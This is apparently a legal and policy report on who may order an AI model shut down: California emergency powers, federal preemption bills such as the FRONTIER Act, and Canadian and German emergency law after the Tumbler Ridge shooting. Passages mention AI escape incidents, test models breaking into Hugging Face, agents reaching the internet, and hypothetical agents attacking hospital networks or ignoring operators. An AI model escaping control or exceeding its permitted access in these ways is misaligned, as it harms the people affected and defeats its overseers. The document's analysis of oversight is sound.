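California's courts mostly upheld Newsom's pandemic orders. In *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), two Republican legislators argued that he could suspend laws in an emergency but not make new ones. A state appeals court disagreed, partly because the governor had to end the emergency as soon as possible and the legislature could end it at any time. In *640 Tenth v. Newsom* (2022), another appeals court rejected a challenge by restaurants and gyms to orders that closed or restricted them.

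In October 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law because the law gave the governor too much of the legislature's power with too few limits. The US Supreme Court also blocked limits on religious gatherings in New York and California that were stricter than the rules for comparable secular activities.

A governor who shut down an AI model could rely on the California rulings, but the comparison is imperfect. Newsom's orders covered whole categories of business, and public health officers could draw on decades of experience with infectious disease to explain the danger. An AI order would probably name one company, and the governor might have little evidence beyond what that company had disclosed. A judge would therefore have more reason to ask whether the governor understood the problem.

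### From SB 1047 to the November report

SB 1047, Senator Wiener's 2024 bill, would not have let the governor order an AI system shut down, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order it. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million to train and use very large amounts of computing, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the California Legislature's text. That meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

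Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (PYMNTS, *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*). In his veto letter, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but worried that the bill would hold back innovation, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

Two years later, after the AI escape incidents, the Governor of California asked for advice on some of the measures he had vetoed. His executive order of September 18, 2026 gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with Cal OES. According to the governor, one task was to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models, which independent organisations would test on an ongoing basis. The order instructed state agencies and did not require AI companies to build anything.

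The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would normally get the first chance to act. The report describes several levels of intervention rather than a shutdown power alone, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Officials could intervene in a company's work if they found that its models were at risk of going rogue, according to a Politico article quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026).

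Parag Amin, a lawyer interviewed by Newsweek, compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison works for the duty to build a switch but less well for the state's power to use it, because using a fire extinguisher does not cut off all of a business's customers.

The report also proposes letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The limit would be more a rule for ordinary times than an emergency power, and it would be difficult to write. If the law used that definition, a company might avoid the limit by having one engineer approve each step. The disclosures could help officials see whether that engineer was making real decisions.

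Governor-elect Becerra's pledge on incident reporting also covers "real shutdown authority". In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". In his campaign's *Artificial Intelligence*, he had also promised to consult the industry.

The companies have said more about audits than about shutdowns. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer told CalMatters that it was encouraged to see the report advance discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to outside monitoring. Neither appears to have endorsed letting the state shut down its models, which would be a much larger concession.

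California voters could also create such a power. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a proposed initiative for a state AI commission that could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. The text, published by the California Attorney General, relies on the police power and contains a statement that the measure does not take anyone's property, though courts would decide whether it does. The initiative does not appear to have become law.

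### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has already forced a company to withdraw an advanced model. The Commerce Department's June export control order against Anthropic formally applied only to foreign nationals, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that it amounted to a demand to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from the public entirely. Anthropic presumably could not check every user's nationality, and export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

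The order was quick and reached users everywhere. But Bullock, who works on policy at the Institute for Law and AI, calls its legal basis potentially questionable because Congress did not design export controls for advanced AI models. He also objects that the company got no due process, meaning a fair chance to see and answer the government's case. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so Anthropic would have had difficulty getting a judge to examine the evidence.

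Other critics worried about the precedent. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, AI developers could have their flagship products suspended with little notice. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw further evidence that companies and others needed more stable regulation.

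Bullock describes Commerce's action as a de facto licensing regime, even though Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier. A company can plan for a strict rule it knows about in advance, but Anthropic had no chance to plan for this one.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

California could make the same mistake. In his summary of the November report, Newsom gives the shutdown authority to "the state" without naming an official. Bullock praised the report itself for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, but legislators still have to turn that guidance into law.

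The governor is a sensible choice to make the final decision, because a shutdown could disrupt hospitals and businesses, and voters should know who is responsible. Cal OES could recommend a shutdown after consulting engineers from outside the company. If the governor can't be reached within an hour, the director of Cal OES should be able to order a short pause.

The finding behind a shutdown order should be more specific than "dangerous". Officials might have to state in writing that the system was likely to cause deaths or serious damage, that the company could not or would not stop it, and that no narrower step would work. They should not always have to show that the company refused, since it might cooperate fully and still be too slow.

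The company should also get a quick review. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let federal officials close a dangerous mine without a hearing first. It relied partly on the clear standard Congress had set and on the owner's right to a prompt review afterwards, including a decision on temporary relief within five days. California could copy this by letting a shutdown take effect immediately but lapse after, say, five days unless a judge extended it. That would give the state enough time to contain many incidents while limiting the harm from a mistaken order.

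Bullock doubts that states can manage this sort of work, arguing that the federal government has far more expertise and is the only body that can realistically lead complex national security projects. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have an opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts. A federal agency with good engineers and a clear law would judge a dangerous model better than a governor would. But until Congress creates one, a governor might be the only official willing to act, and Californians would be among those at risk.

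### An order to a San Francisco company

Suppose a San Francisco company runs a model on servers in Oregon and Texas for customers around the world. Agents using the model begin disabling hospital networks in Fresno and Sacramento. The company wants to keep the model running while it looks for a fix, but California's governor proclaims an emergency and orders the company to shut it down everywhere.

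The company's San Francisco headquarters helps the governor. California police could not enter the Texas data centre, but a California court can give orders to a company based in the state, and the company's staff could stop the Texas servers remotely. If the company were based in Seattle, California's governor might have to ask Washington's governor for help.

The company could first argue that California was regulating business in other states. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised most of the animals. But that law applied only to pork sold in California. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down a California requirement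 to pay royalties on art that the state's residents sold elsewhere.

The governor could avoid most of this dispute by ordering the company to block only Californian customers. But an agent working for someone in Ohio could still attack a hospital in Fresno, which is the governor's best argument for a worldwide order. That argument would be strong on Monday, when hospitals were losing their networks, and weaker after a month, when the danger might have passed and customers in other countries were still without the service.

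The company might also claim that the order violated free speech, since the model writes text that people want to read. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban a platform with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the government's concern was data collection by a foreign adversary, not the videos. An order to stop hacking has a similar justification, but an order prompted by the model's political answers would be much harder to defend.

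If the company got the evidence that afternoon and a hearing the same week, the governor could rely on *Hodel* to defend the order against a due process challenge. A vague order with no end date or hearing would be much easier to challenge.

Finally, the company could demand compensation, arguing that the state had taken its property. It would probably lose if the shutdown was short. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, and the California court in *640 Tenth* rejected a similar claim over pandemic restrictions. The state would, however, have to pay if it commandeered the company's servers for its own use.

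### Hospitals and copied weights

Even a lawful order could do harm. If other hospitals used the same model to read scans or check prescriptions, switching it off without warning could endanger their patients. A better order would first disable the agents' ability to run commands on other computers, while leaving the hospitals a version that could only answer questions. If the attacks continued, the governor could then order a full shutdown. But the company would have to build these controls beforehand, which is a good reason for the several levels of intervention in the November report.

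Officials should also test a shutdown before they need one. A planned one-hour test, with notice to customers, would show whether the company could stop the model and which hospitals had no substitute for it. Some customers would complain, but they would learn about any problems when nobody was in danger.

A shutdown order cannot stop people from running copies of a model's weights that were stolen or that the company let them download. The order could make matters worse, because defenders would lose access to the model while attackers kept it. Cutting power to a data centre would not stop copies running elsewhere either, and would risk disturbing the grid.

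Shutdown powers would therefore work best on models that companies are still testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Hospitals do not yet depend on these models, and the developer usually has the only copy. But the state also knows least about them. OpenAI's staff saw its agents reaching the internet in May, but California could not have ordered a pause without knowing this. A shutdown power would be much more useful alongside the November report's proposals for outside monitors and wider incident reporting.

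### When the governor and the President disagree

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state order, but a President's wishes alone do not. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. If President Trump told the San Francisco company to ignore the governor, the company would need to know which federal law he was relying on.

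The President might find legal authority to override a governor's shutdown order if the AI system does military work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets Presidents put military orders ahead of a company's other customers, though Congress has to renew those powers periodically. States also cannot directly regulate federal operations, so a governor could not easily stop a copy of an AI model that the Pentagon ran itself.

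| Governor's position | President's position | What the company would probably have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Says it should keep running, but cites no law | Shut it down |
| Shut the model down | Requires it for military work under a valid federal law | Keep it running for that work only |
| Keep it running for hospitals | Orders its withdrawal under valid export controls | Withdraw it |
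| Keep buying from the company | Stops federal agencies from buying | Sell to the state but not to those agencies |

The last case resembles one from early 2026. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms that barred military uses of its AI, as Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it had refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label on March 26, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

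Four days later, Newsom ordered the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal labels of this kind. If the officer finds a label improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company (Governor of California, 2026). This conflict was fairly easy to manage because each government was choosing its own suppliers. A conflict over a shutdown would be harder, since the company cannot both run a service and shut it down.

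The company would probably ask a federal court for an emergency ruling, which could take hours or days. Its engineers would have to decide what to do in the meantime. If the attacks on the hospitals were continuing, pausing the agents would usually be the safer choice, since the company could restart them after the ruling. The governor and federal officials could make that decision easier by agreeing to a short pause while they disputed who had authority.

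## Can Washington remove the states' role?

Congress could override the AI reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois by statute, but the President cannot do so by executive order. Members of Congress have tried since 2025, but none of their bills has become law. Even the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have replaced all three state laws, would have left governors, attorneys general and utility commissions with most of the powers they would use during an AI incident.

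### Why an executive order is not enough

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It is clearest when Congress writes in a statute that states may not regulate something, which is called express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption. If Commerce lawfully ordered a developer to keep a software flaw secret and a state law required the developer to publish it, the developer could not obey both, so the federal order would prevail. This is called conflict preemption, and it also covers state laws that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

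Congress occasionally regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room, which lawyers call field preemption. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate radiation hazards at nuclear plants. It still let California block new plants because the state justified its ban on economic grounds. A court would struggle to find field preemption in AI safety, where Congress has passed very few rules.

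Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials, and it can override state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the President power over the matter. Agency regulations can sometimes override state law, but the agency needs authority from Congress, and no statute gives any agency general authority over AI models.

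### From the moratorium to the December order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Institute for Law and AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace them. Senate supporters shortened it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws (those that do not single out AI) and tied it to new broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

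Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that November and failed again. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that the laws burdened interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The Commerce Department was to identify states with burdensome AI laws and, as far as the law allowed, deny them money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.

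Each part of the order depends on legal authority outside the order itself. The task force can win in court only if a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Agencies can attach new conditions to grants only if Congress allows it, and courts have rejected immigration conditions on emergency grants. The communications commission would have to explain how its authority over phone and broadcast companies extends to AI developers. The order could still influence a governor who needs the broadband money and wants to avoid years in court.

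In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado then replaced the law with what Bullock calls less onerous requirements. No court appears to have blocked the incident reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois.

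### What the Great American AI Act would have barred

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft. Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to Commerce's AI center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent.

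State attorneys general could have chosen to receive these reports and asked courts to enforce the rules, but the summary mentions no such option for state emergency agencies. Cal OES would have had to rely on California's attorney general to pass on a report that developers now send directly to Cal OES.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would have barred state and local governments for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It exempted generally applicable laws, common law remedies, rules about deployment or use, and any authority the act gave the states. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act*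 (2026) calls the preemption "important but limited".

The preemption might not have been very limited in practice. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no firm precedent. He expects them to look at what a state law does as well as how legislators worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The state said it was regulating sales, but the Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses' operations, which only the federal government could do. A state that banned the sale of models trained in a certain way could lose for the same reason.

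"Generally applicable" is vague too. LawAI cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which legislators passed because of AI but which protects musicians' voices from copying by any technology. Similarly, if a state added "AI incident" to the list of disasters in its emergency statute, a company might argue that the law now singled out AI. The state could reply that preparing for a disaster does not regulate how anyone develops a model, and it would probably win.

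| State power | Would it survive the June draft? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | Probably not, at least for models still in testing | The law applies only to AI developers |
| A statute allowing the state to shut down AI models | Partly | The state could act on released models but probably not on training or testing |
| A governor's general emergency powers | Yes | They cover every kind of disaster |
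| An attorney general's consumer protection suit | Yes | Consumer law applies to every business |
| A utility commission's order to stop using an AI product | Yes | It controls how a utility uses a product already on the market |

The act's effect on SB 53 is less clear than the sponsors suggested. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws that the act would "federalize". But if a model running a water plant ignored its operators, California could argue that a report about it concerned use after deployment, which the draft left to the states. That argument would fail for a report on the Hugging Face break-in, because the report would have concerned a test. California might therefore have kept its reports on released models but lost its reports on unreleased ones, which could give the earliest warning.

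The draft would have weakened a shutdown statute in a similar way, by limiting states' power to regulate development. A state could probably still order a company to stop offering a released model. But requiring the company to build an off switch before release would regulate development, and so would ordering it to stop a test, when a shutdown power would be most useful.

The powers that would survive could also be challenged, depending on how officials used them. A California governor's emergency order has the force of law, so a company could argue that an order to stop training a model was itself a law regulating development. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, but it asks the court to make the company change how it tests its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order would, in effect, regulate development. Bonta could answer that the draft preserved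 general laws and common law remedies, and that a court has to be able to stop a practice it finds illegal. A claim that depended on a breach of SB 53 would be harder for him to defend.

### How the July bill narrowed the bar

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected it to override unrelated measures, such as a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The Democratic leaders of a House AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

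Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would ban new state obligations on transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could keep their rules on child safety and on their own purchases of AI. Trahan's office says that change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption of state safeguards in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

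A state shutdown statute would have had a better chance of surviving under this wording, because ordering a shutdown is not one of the three areas. California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline would have been less likely to survive, since it would be a new reporting obligation. The summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" could be read to exempt SB 53.

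The July bill would also have given the federal government much stronger emergency powers than a governor has. The commerce secretary could have restricted a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The company could have demanded a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order could have cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with the $1,000 fine for disobeying a California emergency order. No other federal official could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds, which would have made it harder to repeat June's improvised order against Anthropic.

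Under the bill, developers would have reported critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The summary's definition of these incidents includes stolen weights and loss of control, and doesn't mention that anyone must be injured. If the full definition is the same, the bill would have closed the main gaps in SB 53, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

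### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The July text went to committee as H.R. 9925 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

By early December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the revised act with two other proposals and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

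The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a rule that might have helped Hugging Face recover its costs. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

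If one of these passed, California could keep SB 53 and strengthen it. Companies might then have to report to both Commerce and Cal OES, unless Cal OES used its existing power to accept the federal report instead. Supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, where opponents of state regulation could insist on restoring preemption in exchange for their votes.

### The case for federal control

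A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it makes sense for one regulator to judge whether that model is safe. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the July bill as a source of "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte). The three states' deadlines already differ, and 50 legislatures could easily produce conflicting rules on testing. A company's best engineers might spend their time complying with all of them.

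Federal agencies can also find out more than state agencies can. A federal regulator could compare the NSA's classified test results with a developer's own account far more easily than Cal OES could. Bullock argues that such expertise takes years to build, so the government should start before the need is urgent. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for Commerce's AI center, which now receives $15 million.

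State regulators have struggled to set detailed requirements. Bullock points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general account of how it manages risk. California cannot make the company say more, but under the June draft Commerce could have set a minimum standard. Illinois will require audits, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones.

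### The case for keeping the states

The states have passed laws while Congress has not. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI also produced allegations that were new to the public. A federal regulator might have uncovered the same information, but there wasn't one.

States would also run most of the response, and a report sent only to Commerce might not reach them in time. Federal agencies may not be willing to use all their legal powers. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

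Removing state laws too early could leave nobody to receive incident reports. The July bill gave Commerce 180 days to set up a confidential way to report incidents, according to PolicyRisk. If the ban on state reporting rules took effect first, the gap could last six months even if Commerce met its deadline. CISA's long delay over the CIRCIA reporting rule suggests that Commerce might miss it.

The reporting system Congress might remove has achieved little so far. SB 53 did not catch the Hugging Face break-in, so California would lose little by giving up the law as it stands, but much more if Congress stopped it from passing a better version in 2027. Bullock worries that preemption could lock in rules written for the models of 2026, because states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

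### How they could divide the work

Congress can stop states from regulating AI companies, but it cannot make state agencies run a federal programme, a practice the Supreme Court calls commandeering. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court ruled that Congress could not force states to choose between taking ownership of radioactive waste and regulating it as Congress wanted. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. Congress therefore could not order Cal OES to assess incident reports for Commerce, or order a state's National Guard under the governor's command to disconnect a faulty model.

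The rule also limits how Congress can preempt state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures rather than regulating private businesses. A federal law that simply told states not to regulate AI might face the same objection. Congress could probably avoid this by giving AI companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. In *Murphy*, the Court read the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as giving airlines such a right.

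Congress can still ask states for help and pay them, as long as they have a real choice. It can also let states run a federal programme themselves or leave the job to federal officials. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for surface mining in *Hodel*, the 1981 case that also allowed emergency closures. Letting attorneys general opt in to incident reports is also voluntary. The Court did not decide in *Printz* whether Congress may require states simply to give information to federal agencies, so a law requiring Cal OES to forward every report to CISA might be valid, but a grant condition would be legally safer.

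LawAI argues for dividing authority gradually, with Congress overriding narrow groups of state laws after it decides what should replace them. Electricity regulation developed this way. Cities regulated electricity first, states began taking over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal commission control of interstate wholesale sales while states kept control of sales to homes and businesses. Nobody could have sensibly divided authority that way in the 1880s, when a power plant could serve only customers a few miles away.

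Bullock would let Congress replace the states' rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal versions if it left their other AI laws alone. But the federal rules might differ from the state rules they replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft changed the definition of a critical safety incident, added a revenue threshold for frontier developers and used different penalties.

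Washington could sensibly take the main responsibility for judging models and setting rules for developers, while states kept their emergency powers and general laws. State emergency agencies, as well as attorneys general, should get a copy of the report on any incident that affects their residents. State reporting duties should end only after the federal system has operated for several months and an exercise has shown that it can warn a county the same day.

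## How do Canada, Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom divide these powers?

In all four countries, local and regional governments run most emergency responses, as they do in the United States. Their national governments generally have firmer duties to consult the regions than the US government does, and Australia's can also give orders to private companies more easily. But none of the four appears to have published a plan for an AI emergency that divides the work between the national government and local and regional governments. Where the law requires AI developers to report incidents, the reports go to a national or European body, which might not pass them on to local officials.

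### Canada's emergency laws

Every Canadian province has its own emergency law. In British Columbia, the minister responsible can declare a provincial emergency for 28 days at a time and then order evacuations, restrict travel or use private property.

Canada's federal cabinet can declare a national emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, but only if no other federal law can deal with the situation. Usually the danger must also exceed what a province has the capacity or authority to handle. The cabinet must consult the affected provinces first. If a disaster mainly affects one province, the cabinet cannot act until that province's government says it can't cope. The disasters listed in the act include accidents, so an AI incident that poisoned several cities' water might qualify. The cabinet could then order people to provide essential services they are competent to provide, for reasonable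 pay. That might include an AI company's engineers in Canada.

Canada has used the Emergencies Act once. On the morning of February 14, 2022, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau spoke to the premiers about truckers blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings. Several premiers objected, but he declared an emergency that afternoon. Banks then froze protesters' accounts without a court order, and towing companies had to remove trucks. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, partly because police outside Ottawa had managed with their ordinary powers. An appeals court upheld that ruling in January 2026.

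The rulings make the act hard to use in an AI incident. Within days, the cabinet would need evidence that the provinces and existing laws could not deal with a faulty model, and a court might examine that evidence two years later.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security takes reports of cyber incidents from anyone, and reporting is mostly voluntary. In June 2025 the government proposed requiring operators in banking, telecoms, energy and transport to report incidents to the Centre. Federal and provincial emergency ministers meet regularly, and a province that needs soldiers or aircraft sends the federal government a formal request.

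### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In Canada's hardest AI case so far, a company did not pass on a warning. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24 (2026). The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

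OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and staff had then reviewed it. The staff did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

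OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and did not mention its concerns. A day later it asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, according to meadowlakeNOW's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI apparently had no ready way to reach the police in Canada.

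It is hard to know whether a warning would have saved anyone. British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that officers had already made several mental health calls to the home and seized guns there, which the lawful owner later petitioned to get back. A call from OpenAI might have mattered most in deciding that petition. The criminal case is also still open, and a 30-year-old from Washington State faces charges in connection with the shooting (Holliday, 2026, *‘I shot them’*).

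California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report either, because the casualties were below its threshold and nobody had lost control of the chatbot.

### What British Columbia and Ottawa demanded

British Columbia wanted a legal duty to report. Premier David Eby said AI companies could not be trusted to choose their own reporting thresholds, and asked the federal government for a national minimum standard. Separate provincial rules would have left companies with up to ten different thresholds.

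The Canadian government first asked OpenAI for promises. Solomon summoned the company's representatives on February 24 and said that Canadians expected companies to escalate credible warnings "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, O'Leary promised Canadian police a direct contact. She also wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. Sam Altman later agreed to review older flagged cases under the new standard, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. CKOM reports that Solomon would also ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model.

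The federal government then introduced an online safety bill on June 10. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed it but complained that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a new Digital Safety Commission to write guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The test is whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person.

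That test is lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025 because it does not require imminent danger, so the attacker's account would have been more likely to meet it. But a company could ignore the guidelines. It would only have to disclose its criteria for calling the police, "if any", and how often it had called them. A chatbot would also have to end a conversation when a user expressed an intention to kill, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

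Naming the RCMP works well in British Columbia, where the force also serves as the provincial police under contract. Ontario and Quebec have their own provincial forces, and most large cities have their own police, so the RCMP would have to forward a warning about someone in Toronto. The bill also covers only services that the public can use, so it would not apply to models in testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

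Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that Canada should make companies publish their safety policies rather than pass more of their users' conversations to the police. He points out that Solomon had to meet with executives to learn what OpenAI's policies were. A broad duty to report could also overwhelm the police with reports about crime novels and bad jokes. But publishing a policy would not oblige a company to report a threat. A narrow duty covering the most serious threats, along with the bill's existing requirement to publish figures, would address much of both concerns.

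British Columbia may still get its duty. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported that a House committee would begin hearings in the week of November 16. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee. On December 1, Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reported that the government was willing to change the bill.

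British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police, according to Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026). *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Sharma said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. Eby had said in February that the police already held the transcripts, so the provincial government might have to rely on a Californian judge to get evidence that officers in the province have had for months.

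### Germany: federal help, on request

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes the federal government responsible for civil protection in war and leaves peacetime disasters to the 16 states. In most states, the head of a rural district or the mayor of a large city declares a disaster. That can be too slow, as in July 2021, when the Ahrweiler district declared a disaster only after 11 p.m., hours after the river Ahr had begun flooding villages. More than 130 people died in the valley.

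District officials can also declare a disaster over a cyberattack. The same month, ransomware shut down the offices of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district in eastern Germany, and stopped it from paying welfare benefits. The district's head declared a disaster, apparently the first in Germany over a cyberattack, and kept it in force for almost seven months. Soldiers and federal cyber specialists came to help.

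In Germany, Article 35 of the Basic Law requires federal and state authorities to assist each other. A state can also ask for soldiers or other states' police after a natural disaster or a "particularly serious accident". If the danger extends beyond one state, the federal government can instruct state governments to lend their police to each other. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, can end these measures at any time. Under the US Supreme Court's rulings on commandeering, Congress could not order governors to lend their police in this way.

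Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that an "accident" could be deliberate, so an AI-enabled attack on a chemical plant could count as one. It is much less certain that a model corrupting hospital records without being noticed would count.

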